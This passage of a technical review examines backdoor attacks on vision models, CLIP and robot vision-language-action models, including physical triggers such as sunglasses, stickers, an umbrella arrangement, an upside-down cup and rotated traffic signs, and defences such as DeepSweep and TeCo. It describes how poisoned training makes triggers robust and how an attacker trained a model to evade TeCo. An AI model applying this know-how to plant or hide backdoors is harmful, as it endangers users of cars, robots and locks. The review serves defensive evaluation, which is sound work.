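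Xue and colleagues' glasses worked only 9% of the time in hard scenes without varied training, while Wenger and colleagues' sunglasses worked at least 94% of the time. Using a real object as the trigger evidently doesn't guarantee robustness. The two studies used different objects and photographs, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Xue and colleagues' own comparison comes close, because the main difference there is the training.

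### Do fragile triggers make physical attacks impractical?

Li and colleagues expected ordinary backdoor attacks to fail when the trigger was photographed. They printed a few CIFAR-10 images stamped with the trigger, photographed them from near and far, and added some photographs of things unlike anything in the dataset. The model trained with a fixed corner square as its trigger labeled every picture correctly, while the model trained on flipped and shrunken triggers classified every one as a deer. Both models were tested on the same pictures, so the comparison is fair, but a handful of prints is weak evidence for any particular success rate.

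The 2026 comparison by Liang and colleagues supports the same conclusion with more varied objects. They attacked CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and can classify a picture by choosing the best-fitting caption. They printed the triggers as stickers and put them on more than ten kinds of object, including fruit, dishes and detergent bottles. In the photographs, they deliberately included bent stickers, awkward angles, changing light and partial occlusion.

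The success rate of a BadNets patch fell from 97% in digital tests to 18% in the photographs. The success rate of an earlier attack called BadCLIP fell from 99% to zero. The new attack, BadCLIP++, places a pattern like a QR code at random positions in the training images, and its success rate fell from almost 100% to 65%. All the models still recognised about 75% of the clean photographs, so unrecognisable pictures don't explain the failures.

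BadCLIP++ differs from its rivals in its pattern, captions and training method as well as its varied positions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The description of the physical test gives the kinds of object but not the number of photographs, so the margin of error around 65% is unknown. Liang and colleagues concede that their sticker is still sensitive to angle, light and occlusion.

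The claim that fragility makes physical attacks impractical therefore holds fairly well for fixed digital patches, although a success rate of 5% or 18% may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying at a door camera. The claim fails for objects that a model has learned from varied photographs, such as the bandana and sunglasses. An attacker does not always need real photographs for training, either. When Wenger and colleagues trained models on digitally pasted sunglasses and bandanas, the real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones.

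Variety in training seems to matter more than the number of poisoned pictures. Xue and colleagues tested from 5 to 100 poisoned pictures, using the forehead square and a single target. With 50, the backdoor worked in 90% of hard scenes after varied training and in 15% after unvaried training. Adding more unvaried pictures didn't close the gap.

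## Testing triggers against object detectors and robots

With a classifier, a tester only checks whether the picture's one label is the target. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A backdoor can make it mislabel an object, miss one or report one that isn't there. The trigger also grows in the frame as the camera approaches, and the detector can respond to it in any of many successive frames. A robot acts on what it sees, so the attacker cares about its movements over many frames.

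A success rate from single photographs, like those in the tests of stickers and sunglasses, therefore doesn't carry over to object detectors or robots. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test attacks on these systems directly. In all of them, the researchers tested an attack they had proposed themselves, often against rival attacks that they also ran, so low figures for the rivals deserve as much caution as high figures for the new attack.

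### Counting success when a detector draws boxes

The tester first needs a rule for deciding whether a predicted box $\hat b$ belongs to a real object with box $b$. The usual one is intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(\hat b, b) = \frac{\text{area shared by the two boxes}}{\text{total area the two boxes cover}}$$

If one square 100 pixels wide sits 20 pixels to the right of another, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. If the offset is 40 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.43. *BadDet+* counts a match when the IoU is 0.5 or more, and the "@50" in the names of its measures refers to this threshold.

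Let $D_i(c)$ be 1 if the detector gives label $c$ to at least one box that matches object $i$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ triggered objects with true labels $y_i$ and a target label $y_t$, the measures for an attack that relabels objects are

$$\mathrm{ASR@50} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(y_t) \qquad \mathrm{TDR@50} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(y_i)$$

TDR (true detection rate) is the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their real label. An attack that hides objects succeeds when the detector no longer finds the object under its real label, so ASR@50 is the average of $1 - D_i(y_i)$. In both cases the trigger goes on one object at a time, in a separate copy of the picture.

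Evaluating a relabelling attack requires both ASR@50 and TDR@50 because a detector can put two boxes on the same object, one with the attacker's label and one with the real label. On COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, an earlier attack called BadDet had an ASR@50 of 99.5% against a detector called FCOS, but its TDR@50 was 75.9%. At least 75.4% of the objects must have had both labels (99.5 + 75.9 − 100), and the attack replaced the real label on only about 24%. The newer attack in *BadDet+* had a similar ASR@50 of 99.3%, but its TDR@50 was 2.8%. Whether a double label would cause a car to misidentify an object depends on how the rest of its software chooses between the two boxes.

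Hiding attacks have a different measurement problem. Some earlier work judged them by mean average precision (mAP), which falls when a detector misses objects, but also when it draws extra or badly placed boxes. One such attack, UBA, cut the mAP of a detector called Faster R-CNN to 3.8 out of 100 on triggered pictures, even though only 44% of the objects disappeared. Duplicate and stray boxes probably caused much of the drop.

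Detectors sometimes miss objects even when no trigger is present, so a disappearance rate needs to be compared with the miss rate for the same objects without the trigger. This comparison matters most for small and distant objects. The digital tests in *BadDet+* made the trigger a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side and left out triggers under 4 pixels. This excluded objects whose shorter side was under 40 pixels, so the tests provide little evidence about distant road signs.

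Two papers could also report different success rates for the same backdoor if one counts objects and the other counts pictures. In one place, *DETOUR* describes its success rate as a share of objects, but its formula for targeted mislabelling counts a whole picture as a success if at least one object in it gets the target label. If a trigger gives each object the target label 30% of the time, independently, the success rate counted by object would be 30%. Counted by picture, with five objects in each, it would be 83%, because $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$.

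### Changing the trigger's size and position

A trigger on an object changes size with the object, which weakens some detector backdoors. *BadDet+* retested Align, an object-hiding attack that trains the detector on triggers of one fixed size. Align hid 62% of objects from Faster R-CNN when the test triggers were that size, but 38% when they were scaled to fit each object. Two other detectors showed similar drops, of 23 and 19 percentage points. All three drops disappeared when the researchers varied the trigger's size during training, so the fragility came from the training data and not from the pattern, as with the corner square.

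*DETOUR* measured the effect of trigger size on DETR, a detector that combines convolutional layers with a transformer. A trigger trained at 50 pixels wide, in the top left corner of a 640-pixel picture, worked 87% of the time at that size. It worked about 70% of the time when enlarged to 100 pixels and less than 10% of the time when shrunk to 10 pixels. Shrinking, which corresponds to moving the trigger away from the camera, did much more harm than enlarging, probably because a detector reduces the picture's resolution as it processes it and a small trigger disappears early.

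Position had an even larger effect. The same study placed a 50-pixel trigger at positions 50 pixels apart across the whole picture and averaged the success rates. Averaged over six attack goals, a BadNets patch trained in one corner worked 94% of the time in that corner but only 21% of the time across all positions. Success varied widely by goal. Across all positions, the patch made the detector relabel objects as "person" only 4% of the time, but report imaginary objects with random labels 58% of the time.

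The alternative was a picture of a mug, which the researchers had photographed from several angles and pasted into the training images at many sizes and positions. It also worked 94% of the time in the corner, and 91% of the time across all positions. With a 70-pixel mug, the average across positions was 87%. Because these tests pasted the mug into stored images, they are evidence that the backdoor tolerates movement, resizing and new viewpoints, but not that it would survive a real camera's blur and lighting.

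Earlier work on vision transformers had moved triggers only in whole patches. In a smaller experiment, *DETOUR* moved a 50-pixel trigger in steps of 2, 3 or 4 pixels near its training corner, and it worked about 83% of the time with each step size. Across the whole picture, the same single-corner training gave an average success rate of about 6%, so the backdoor tolerated small shifts but not large ones. DETR's convolutional layers may partly explain that tolerance, so a pure transformer might behave differently.

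*BadDet+* trained some models with the trigger at a fixed place on each traffic sign and others with it at random places, then tested each model on new pictures with the same kind of placement. Random placement cut UBA's success rate against FCOS from 62% to 33%, but cut the new attack's only from 94% to 84%. Because the training and test placements matched, as they did for the relocated sunglasses and bandana, these results don't show whether a trigger learned at one fixed place still works at another.

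### Photographed signs

For a more realistic test, *BadDet+* took the models trained on digitally altered street scenes and ran them on photographs of real traffic signs carrying a real blue square. The table gives the new attack's results, in percent, after training with random trigger positions, with the digital test first and the photographs second.

| Detector | Signs hidden | Signs given the target label | Real label still detected in the relabelling attack |
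|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 84 / 62 | 93 / 81 | 17 / 40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89 / 63 | 97 / 86 | 9 / 29 |
| DINO | 92 / 77 | 90 / 81 | 5 / 19 |
| YOLOv5 | 87 / 69 | 87 / 67 | 14 / 35 |

The photographs weakened the attack on every detector but were far from disabling it. Relabelling weakened more than the middle column shows, because the detectors also gave the real label more often.

A misplaced square can't explain most of the loss. When the researchers tested the models trained with fixed positions on photographs with the square in the matching place, the attack still weakened on every detector. The share of signs hidden from FCOS, for example, fell from 94% to 60%, a bigger drop than after training with random positions. The other possible causes, which all varied together in the test, are the colour of the real square, the light, the viewing angle, the sharpness of the picture and differences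 between the two sets of signs.

ASR@50 alone can make the older BadDet attack look better than the new one on photographed signs, because it doesn't measure whether the detector also keeps the real label. After training with random positions, BadDet gave the target label to 98% of signs on Faster R-CNN, compared with 86% for the new attack. But the detector also kept the real label on 99.5% of the signs, so nearly every sign had both. On YOLOv5 the older attack was better, with more signs relabelled (81%) and fewer real labels left (18%). The researchers reported this result even though it counts against their own method, which makes the rest of their comparison somewhat more credible.

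### An arrangement of objects as the trigger

In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger instead of a fragile pattern. The top of the person's bounding box has to lie within the height of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person's box have to lie within the umbrella box's width. Moving the camera back shrinks both boxes by about the same factor, so these conditions still hold. The backdoor makes the detector call the person a stop sign or miss the person entirely.

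They filmed the scene with a phone and counted success frame by frame. Six videos varied the conditions:

| Light | Distance | Person's angle to the camera | Lowest success rate in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 1–11 m | 90° either way | 99.8% |
| Backlit corridor | 4–12 m | Facing | 100% |
| Strong sun | 3–9 m | 45° left to 90° right | 99.6% |
| Shade and strong sun | 4–8 m | Facing | 99.9% |
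| Indoor | 5.5 m | Full turn | 95.7% |
| Indoor | 1–17 m | Facing | 96.4% |

The lowest rate is the minimum across two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, and both attack goals. No pixel-pattern trigger in this section did as well in front of a camera. The test didn't include a camera turned on its side, which would put the umbrella beside the person in the frame and might well stop the trigger from working.

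The effective sample is smaller than the 5,880 frames in the six videos. At 60 frames per second, those frames cover only 98 seconds, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. If results from the same video had a correlation of just 0.1, the correction used for repeated photographs of one person would reduce them to about 59 independent results. That is still good evidence of a high success rate under these conditions, but not of a difference between 99.2% and 99.7%.

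A trigger this tolerant can also go off by accident. Zhao and colleagues filmed three more videos in which the umbrella moved in and out of the required position. The highest false-trigger rate they report is 3.9%, but this is an average over the three videos. In one video, with a different umbrella, YOLOv8 mistook the person for a stop sign in 11% of the frames that should have been safe, mostly when the umbrella was almost in position. Its attack success rate on properly triggered frames in that video also dropped, to about 92%.

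### From frames to encounters

A frame-by-frame rate doesn't say how often an attack works on a passing car. Suppose a trigger works in 20% of frames (an invented figure) and the car's camera captures ten frames of it. If the frames were independent, the chance that the trigger works at least once would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} = 1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

But the frames show the same sign in the same light, so a trigger that fails in one will probably fail in the next. If all ten frames always gave the same result, the chance of at least one success would be only 20%. The true chance will normally lie between 20% and 89%. For example, if the ten frames were two independent groups of five identical frames, it would be $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%.

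Many systems don't act on a single frame. Tracking software, for example, may ignore an object until it has appeared in several. If the car acts only when at least three of the ten frames get the false label, the chance that it acts falls from 89% to 32% with independent frames. With two views of five identical frames each, the chance stays at 36%, because either view supplies enough frames. So correlation between frames makes it less likely that any frame gets the false label, but can make it more likely that at least three do.

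A hiding attack usually has to succeed in every frame, not just at least once, because a car that misses a sign in one frame can still detect it in the next. If a trigger hides a sign in 62% of frames, the rate for photographed signs on FCOS, the sign would stay hidden through all ten frames less than 1% of the time if the frames were independent ($0.62^{10} \approx 0.8\%$) and 62% of the time if they were identical.

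Testers need to film whole encounters, because no formula can replace this. For each encounter, they should record whether the trigger ever worked, the longest unbroken run of frames in which it worked, and what the complete system did. Each encounter counts as one independent sample.

### Robot arms

A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Researchers usually count success per episode, meaning one attempt at one task. An episode includes all the frames, so there is no need to convert from a per-frame success rate. However, the definition of success varies widely.

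*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the robot fails its task while the trigger is in view. This includes failures that would have happened without the trigger. In one set of simulated tasks, the backdoored model failed 64.4% of the time with the trigger and 17.2% of the time without it. Correcting for the 17.2% base rate gives $(0.644 - 0.172)/(1 - 0.172)$, so the trigger spoiled about 57% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

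Their main trigger is a cup standing upside down. In a different set of simulated tasks, where the robot failed only about 2% of the time without a trigger, they varied one property of the cup at a time:

| Property | Values tested | Share of tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50%, 100% and 200% of normal | Above 95% |
| Size | 1% of normal | 21% |
| Position | Bottom left, bottom centre, left centre | 95% or more |
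| State | Upside down | High |
| State | Upright, or lying on its side | About 10% |

The backdoor worked across a fourfold range of cup sizes, but the next smaller size tested was 1%, so it could stop working anywhere between 50% and 1%. A distant cup might fall in that range. The test also covered only three positions, far fewer than the grid used for DETR, and none was on the right-hand side of the picture.

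Turning the cup disabled the trigger, but resizing or moving it did not. An and colleagues regard this as an advantage because ordinary cups then rarely activate the backdoor. A tester who tried only upright cups would see a failure rate of about 10% and might attribute it to clutter on the table. For a trigger based on an object's state, a rotation test has to turn the object itself as well as the camera image, since the two can give different results.

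All of these figures come from simulation. An and colleagues also set up desk and kitchen scenes for a real robot arm, but they varied size, position and state only in the simulated tasks.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the corner-square experiments, tested a harder goal in *AttackVLA*. They wanted the robot to carry out a whole sequence of actions chosen by the attacker, such as picking up a piece of fried chicken and dropping it in the bin. The trigger combined an object in view with the word "magic" in the instruction. On a real arm, using a model called π0-fast, the attack succeeded in 50% of trials.

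The real arm did no worse than the simulated one. The same kind of model averaged 48% in simulation according to the paper's results table, or 43% according to its introduction. The simulated average covers four sets of tasks with rates of 10%, 44%, 57% and 82%, so a different mix of tasks could easily have put it above or below 50%.

The comparison also doesn't test whether a simulated trigger survives the move to a real camera. The models for the real arm were trained on data from the physical setup and had a blue cube as the visible trigger, whereas the simulated trigger was a popcorn container. The 50% figure shows that a backdoor trained on real scenes can control a real arm. Measuring how much effectiveness is lost between simulation and hardware would require the same trigger and tasks in both.

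A trigger labeled "physical" may exist only in simulation. Li and colleagues list a "physical" version of another attack, BadVLA, with success rates of 95% to 100% on π0-fast, but its trigger was an object rendered inside the simulator. Success also meant only that the robot failed its task, which is much easier to cause than a chosen sequence of movements. The gap between those rates and the 48% for chosen sequences therefore doesn't show that one trigger was more robust than the other.

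### When one activated frame is enough

The model in *FlowHijack* turns each observation into a short block of movements, so one observation that activates the backdoor can control the arm until the model produces the next block. If the next observation doesn't activate the backdoor, the model may steer the arm back and finish the task. The episode then counts as a failed attack, even though the trigger worked briefly.

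Some movements can't be undone, such as opening the gripper while it holds a glass above the floor, so later frames make no difference. A longer sequence, such as carrying an object to a bin, probably needs the backdoor to respond repeatedly, and it could fail if the arm blocks the trigger from view halfway through. The same success rate per frame could therefore produce very different success rates per episode for dropping an object and for moving it to a particular place.

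A tester can measure how long the trigger has to stay recognisable by showing it in a simulator for one block of movements, then two, then five, at different stages of the task, and plotting the outcome against the length of exposure. On a real robot arm, the tester can cover and uncover the trigger at set times, using soft objects and a speed limit in case the backdoor works.

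## Transforming inputs to disable or detect triggers

A defender can try to exploit a trigger's fragility in two ways. One is to alter every input before the model classifies it, hoping to break any trigger. The other is to compare the model's labels for altered copies of an input and flag the input if the labels change in an unusual way. Neither method requires knowing what the trigger looks like.

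### DeepSweep

Flipping or shrinking the input stops a static corner square, but one transformation seldom stops every kind of trigger. Qiu and colleagues searched 71 image functions for their defence, DeepSweep. The best single function, a random mix of shifting, rotating and scaling, lowered average attack success on the three models used for the search from 98.8% to 58.3%. Attack success fell to 25% for a small corner pattern but was still 87% for a watermark across face photographs.

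Of the six functions they shortlisted, three move pixels: the random mix, a shrink with random padding, and a lens-like distortion that bends straight lines. The other three are versions of a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood and so removes small details. DeepSweep uses them in two stages:

1. The defender applies all six functions to 10,000 clean images and trains the suspect model on the results for five more passes. This weakens the backdoor and gets the model used to distorted pictures.
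2. Every incoming image then goes through two of the median filters and the random mix before the model labels it.

Neither stage was enough alone. When Qiu and colleagues applied all six functions to the inputs without the extra training, accuracy on clean face photographs fell from 96% to 40%, and the watermark still worked 36% of the time. The extra training alone stopped the watermark from working, but a square trigger on the same face dataset still worked every time.

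The table gives attack success, then clean accuracy, in per cent. The middle column shows results for the simpler defence, which shrinks the image by four pixels and pads it. Qiu and colleagues used the first three attacks to choose the functions and kept the other five for validation.

| Trigger | No defence | Shrink and pad | DeepSweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint adversarial pattern, CIFAR-10 | 98.5 / 90.0 | 73.5 / 85.5 | 18.0 / 81.0 |
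| Adversarial corner pattern, CIFAR-10 | 99.0 / 89.5 | 98.5 / 85.0 | 8.0 / 82.5 |
| Watermark, faces | 100 / 96.0 | 99.5 / 96.0 | 1.0 / 91.0 |
| Watermark, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 83.0 | 100 / 72.0 | 4.5 / 78.5 |
| Coloured square, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 88.0 | 7.5 / 80.0 | 4.0 / 78.0 |
| Coloured square, faces | 100 / 95.5 | 1.5 / 94.0 | 1.5 / 87.0 |
| White square, traffic signs | 98.5 / 96.0 | 8.0 / 94.5 | 3.5 / 90.5 |
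| White square, each class to the next, CIFAR-10 | 67.0 / 87.5 | 13.0 / 62.5 | 2.0 / 76.5 |
| Average | 95.4 / 90.7 | 50.2 / 83.7 | 5.3 / 83.1 |

DeepSweep did at least as well on the five validation attacks (3.1% on average) as on the three it was tuned on (9.0%), so the search didn't just overfit to those three. But the validation triggers are still squares and watermarks, and Qiu and colleagues don't claim protection against fundamentally different triggers, such as a pair of glasses.

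Shrinking and padding failed against the watermarks but nearly matched DeepSweep against squares. On faces and traffic signs, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 8.5 and 5.5 for DeepSweep. The adversarial corner pattern was an exception, surviving the shrink even though it sat in a corner. Qiu and colleagues had chosen as its target label the class that a clean model assigned to the pattern, so the pattern may have led the model to predict that class wherever it appeared.

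Each figure comes from 200 images, so the 3.5% for traffic signs has a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 7.0%. The results also omit how often triggered images got their true label back. The 10,000 clean images are a bigger problem, because the face dataset has only 11,070 training images. A defender with nine tenths of the training data could consider training a new model instead.

Later work is more critical of transforming inputs without retraining. *REFINE* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, varied the padding in shrink-and-pad and the share of the picture that another method, BDMAE, hides and then repaints. Stronger settings lowered attack success, but *REFINE* concludes that the trade-off with clean accuracy makes such defences ineffective in practice. That conclusion fits the result for the blended trigger on traffic signs in *Lite-BD*, where shrinking the images stopped the attack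 but also eliminated nearly all correct predictions. It seems too strong for the white square on traffic signs, where gaining most of the protection lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points.

### The corruption-consistency test

Liu and colleagues turned their finding about uneven robustness into a detector called TeCo, which needs only the model's final labels. For each incoming image, it works as follows:

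1. Record the model's label for the unaltered image.
2. Apply one corruption, such as blur, at the lowest of five severity levels, and check the label. Raise the severity until the label changes.
3. Write down the level at which it changed, or 6 if it never did.
4. Repeat for all 15 corruptions, which cover noise, blur, weather effects and digital changes such as JPEG compression.
5. Calculate how spread out the recorded levels are, and flag the image if the spread exceeds a threshold.

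The spread is the standard deviation of the $K$ recorded levels $L_k$ around their mean $\bar L$:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(L_k - \bar L)^2}$$

Here is an invented example with only five corruptions:

| Image | Noise | Blur | Fog | Brightness | JPEG | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.49 |
| Triggered | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2.23 |

With a threshold of 1, TeCo would flag only the triggered image.

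The spread is probably larger because the target label depends on one simple pattern. A corruption either damages that pattern or leaves it largely intact, so the label changes early or not at all. The label of a clean photograph depends on many shapes and textures, and most corruptions degrade these at a similar rate. Liu and colleagues offer roughly this explanation but leave a formal theory to future work.

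Their tests of different corruption groups fit this. Combining noise with any one other group gave an average AUROC of at least 0.90, while pairs of groups without noise reached at most 0.76. (AUROC is the chance that a random triggered image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing.) In the earlier experiments, the corner square and the clean photographs also differed most under noise. The square survived noise that ruined the model's accuracy on everything else.

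TeCo therefore detects triggers that survive some corruptions better than others. If a trigger survives every corruption at every level, all its recorded levels are 6, the spread is zero and the image passes. The corruptions also leave the trigger roughly in place, so a trigger that fails only when it moves produces little spread for TeCo to detect.

### How well TeCo detects triggers

Across seven attacks, five datasets and four networks, the AUROC averaged 0.943. The F1 score, which combines the share of correct alarms with the share of triggered images caught, averaged 0.939. The weakest result in the main comparison was 0.682, for an ordinary BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 with a small transformer-based network.

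The F1 figure is optimistic because Liu and colleagues chose the best threshold for each case after seeing the results. A fixed threshold of 1 classified about 79% of images correctly, in test sets with roughly equal numbers of clean and triggered images. Setting the threshold from ten clean images raised accuracy to about 90%.

Real systems are unlikely to see equal numbers of clean and triggered images. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, TeCo wrongly flagged 12% of clean images and missed 4% of triggered ones, even with the best thresholds. If one input in 1,000 carries a trigger, TeCo would raise about 120 false alarms for each attack it caught. False alarms are more common if the model has no backdoor. On a clean traffic-sign model, thresholds calculated from backdoored models flagged about 55% of clean images. Liu and colleagues suggest using that difference to tell clean models from backdoored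 ones, which is reasonable, but anyone who adds TeCo to a model as a precaution should first measure its false alarms on that model.

TeCo leaves the image used for the final prediction unaltered, so its drawbacks are false alarms and computing time rather than lower accuracy. In the worst case, the model has to label 75 corrupted copies of each image. Using fewer severity levels reduces this number, and in most of the tests it weakened detection only slightly.

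An attacker can also train a model to evade TeCo. Liu and colleagues did this by penalising the model when corruption changed its outputs differently for clean and triggered images. For the BadNets patch, the penalty either ruined clean accuracy or cut attack success to between 30% and 37%. With an invisible trigger that varies from image to image, it lowered TeCo's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.868 to 0.591, while the attack still worked 92% of the time and clean accuracy dropped by only three points. The same method failed on two other datasets, where the AUROC stayed at about 0.91, so the evasion isn't reliable. But even one success with so little loss of accuracy is a serious weakness in a test meant to work against unknown attackers.

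Recent evaluations have mostly applied consistency tests to other tasks, where they do badly. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) reports that TeCo and three other detectors built for classifiers failed completely on object detectors. Its own method, TRACE, averaged an AUROC of 0.897 over 42 backdoored models. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted TeCo to segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, and found that the scores of 500 clean and 500 triggered images overlapped heavily. Both papers promote their own methods, which could bias the comparisons, but the poor results are plausible because a test based on a single label changing has no obvious equivalent when the output is a set of boxes or a map of labels.

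Related tests have similar trouble. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same. *TED++* (2025) notes that pixel values can't go above 255, which limits how far the test can scale them. *IDEA* (2026) tested it on software agents that operate a computer from screenshots, aiming for false alarms on 1% of clean steps. SCALE-UP never raised an alarm, because its scores take only a few values and the threshold landed on the highest one. STRIP, which blends the input with clean images, caught 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger but at most 16.9% with any other kind. TeCo's scores also become coarser as the defender removes severity levels, so a strict limit on false alarms might make it fail the way SCALE-UP did.

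### Triggers that survive the transformation

An attacker who expects a transformation can train the backdoor to survive it. After Li and colleagues varied the position of their corner-square trigger during training, it worked every time on flipped and shrunken inputs. Shrinking every input would then reduce accuracy on clean inputs without stopping the attack. Abbasi and colleagues similarly say that robust triggers can evade consistency checks.

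Qiu and colleagues argue that this would be difficult against DeepSweep because its transformations are partly random, and they suggest switching between several sets of transformations. Randomness stops the attacker from knowing the exact shift or angle, but the argument isn't very reassuring because the corner square became tolerant through training on random changes. The natural test would have been a trigger trained on DeepSweep's own transformations, but their eight attacks didn't include one.

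### Transformations as triggers

A transformation can also be the trigger, so a defence that transforms inputs could activate the backdoor. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) used a 16-degree anticlockwise rotation in one attack and a six-pixel shift to the right in another. For each attack, they applied the trigger to 5% of the training images and gave those images the target label. They rotated the remaining images randomly by up to 10 degrees, or shifted them by up to three pixels, and kept the correct labels so that the model would learn to ignore smaller changes.

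Both attacks worked on more than 99.6% of images on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. Success dropped sharply at most other angles and shifts, though those near the chosen one still worked fairly often. Xu and colleagues also photographed real traffic signs with an iPhone at several angles. The model gave the target label to every sign at the trigger angle and the correct label at all other angles. They don't say how many photographs they took, so the test shows that the attack can work on real signs but not how often it does.

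The method also requires control of the whole training set, because the attacker transforms the clean images too. In *Just Rotate It*, from the same year, Wu and colleagues only had to add a few rotated, mislabelled images to a training set of about 39,000 traffic signs. Four stop signs turned by 45 degrees and labelled "speed limit 20" made the model misread 69% of stop signs at that angle. About 20 such images raised this to 90%. With 15-degree rotations the rates were lower, at 15% and 66%, probably because ordinary photographs already include slightly tilted signs.

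The physical test used a real stop sign turned to different angles, which were measured with a phone taped to the sign, and 30 photographs were taken at each angle. With the model trained on about 20 poisoned images, the attack worked on 52% of photographs at 15 degrees, 88% at 30 and 90 degrees, and 94% at 45 degrees. This test is better documented than the iPhone test, but it used only one sign, so it is weak evidence about other signs and places. Strong JPEG compression or noise lowered the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, and blur lowered it by about 30.

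They also attacked an object detector by pasting rotated bottles into its training images. When 1% of the training images were poisoned, the detector labelled at least 94% of rotated bottles as people. Another version of the attack makes the detector miss rotated bottles. The backdoored detector missed 84.5% of bottles rotated by 15 degrees and 94.9% of those rotated by 90 degrees, but a clean detector also missed 36% and 80%. At each angle, the backdoor hid about 75% of the bottles that a clean detector would have found.

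### Rotation augmentation moves the weakness

The obvious remedy is to train on randomly rotated images, so the model sees rotated signs with their correct labels. Wu and colleagues tried this on the traffic-sign model with about ten poisoned images. The table gives the percentage attack success at the trigger angle.

| Random rotation in training | 15° trigger | 30° trigger | 45° trigger | 90° trigger |
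|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 73 | 79 | 86 |
| Up to 15° either way | 0 | 66 | 86 | 90 |
| Up to 30° either way | 0 | 0 | 73 | 97 |
| Up to 45° either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94 |

Rotation augmentation disabled the backdoor when its range included the trigger angle. Otherwise, it did little to stop the attack and often made it stronger. Augmentation was less effective on faces, where a 45-degree trigger that worked on people of any class kept a 58% success rate even with rotations of up to 45 degrees.

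Zero attack success at the trigger angle also doesn't rule out success at other angles. Wu and colleagues tested models with triggered signs from all classes at angles around the full circle. With a 30-degree trigger, rotation augmentation of up to 45 degrees cut success at 30 degrees to under 1%. But the range of angles where the attack worked at least half the time moved from 25–45 degrees to 65–80 degrees, with a peak success rate of about 60%. With a 90-degree trigger, the range widened from 75–110 degrees to 60–135 degrees.

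Augmentation rotates the poisoned images too, which explains most of this. If it turns every image by up to $a$ degrees in either direction and the trigger angle is $\beta$, clean images end up between $-a$ and $a$, and poisoned ones between $\beta - a$ and $\beta + a$. Where the ranges overlap, the model learns the correct labels because clean images far outnumber poisoned ones. When $\beta$ is no more than $2a$, only poisoned images fall between $a$ and $\beta + a$, so the model learns the target label there. With $a = 45$, that range is 45 to 75 degrees for a 30-degree trigger and 45 to 135 degrees for a 90-degree trigger, both close to the measured ranges.

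Training on every rotation angle cut attack success to about zero for all four triggers. Wu and colleagues argue that this usually lowers clean accuracy, particularly for traffic signs, where turning an arrow changes its meaning. For the object detector, augmentation with rotations of up to 45 degrees hardly weakened the mislabelling attack, which still succeeded more than 90% of the time at every trigger angle. With the 15-degree trigger, the share of upright bottles that the detector recognised also fell from 69% to 28%. The same augmentation did more against the hiding attack. The detector missed 59% of bottles with the 15-degree trigger, down from 84.5%, and 62% with the 30-degree trigger, down from 92%. A clean detector trained without augmentation missed 36% and 49% at those angles, so the attack still had some effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor survives because augmentation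 rotates the bottle and its background together, so the detector can still tell when a bottle is tilted relative to the scene.

### When a transformation is worth its cost

Let $q$ be the share of inputs with a trigger, $c$ the loss in clean accuracy, $s$ the drop in attack success, and $H$ the harm of one successful attack, measured in ordinary mistakes. A transformation does more good than harm if

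$$q\,s\,H > (1-q)\,c$$

DeepSweep's averages give $c$ = 7.6 points and $s$ = 90.1 points. If a successful attack is no more harmful than any other mistake ($H = 1$), the defence is worth using only if more than one input in 13 carries a trigger. If one in 10,000 does, a successful attack has to be about 840 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. That may be true of a door lock but not of an app that sorts holiday photographs. For shrinking and padding against the white square on traffic signs, the figure is about 170. The formula overstates the defence's benefit, because it counts an attack as harmless whenever the model doesn't assign the target label, even if it assigns another wrong one. If the attacker has trained the backdoor to survive the transformation, $s$ may be close to zero.

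A defender can limit the drawbacks by transforming only the inputs where an attack would matter. For example, a face-recognition lock could check a transformed copy only when the model is about to open the door, and ask for a second form of identification if the labels disagree. If the transformation causes the model to mislabel an authorised person, that person then faces an extra check. This doesn't help against an attack with a different aim, such as keeping someone off a watch list.

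Before deploying any transformation, the defender should apply it to untriggered control images and run them through the suspect model, and through a clean model too if one is available. If the transformation accidentally activates the backdoor, many of the images get the same label, whereas ordinary errors usually spread over several labels.

Average accuracy over random transformations can hide the fact that some of them activate a backdoor. Suppose a defence rotates every input by a random angle of up to 20 degrees either way, and the model has a backdoor triggered by a 16-degree rotation, like the one in *BATT*. If the backdoor responds within two degrees of that angle, the defence activates it on about 10% of clean images, which could be mistaken for a normal loss of accuracy. Testing each angle separately would show the model predicting one label for most images near 16 degrees. Shifts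 also need to be tested separately, in one-pixel steps.

Testers should also break down the results by true class. In the stop-sign attack, rotation changes the labels of only one class in 43. If all classes were equally common, the overall rate would rise by only about 2 points even if every rotated stop sign got the target label. If the defender has retrained the model on transformed images, as in DeepSweep, the test should extend well past the range used in that training, since a backdoor that no longer activates at 30 degrees may now activate at 70.

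## How scanners search for triggers and which ones they miss

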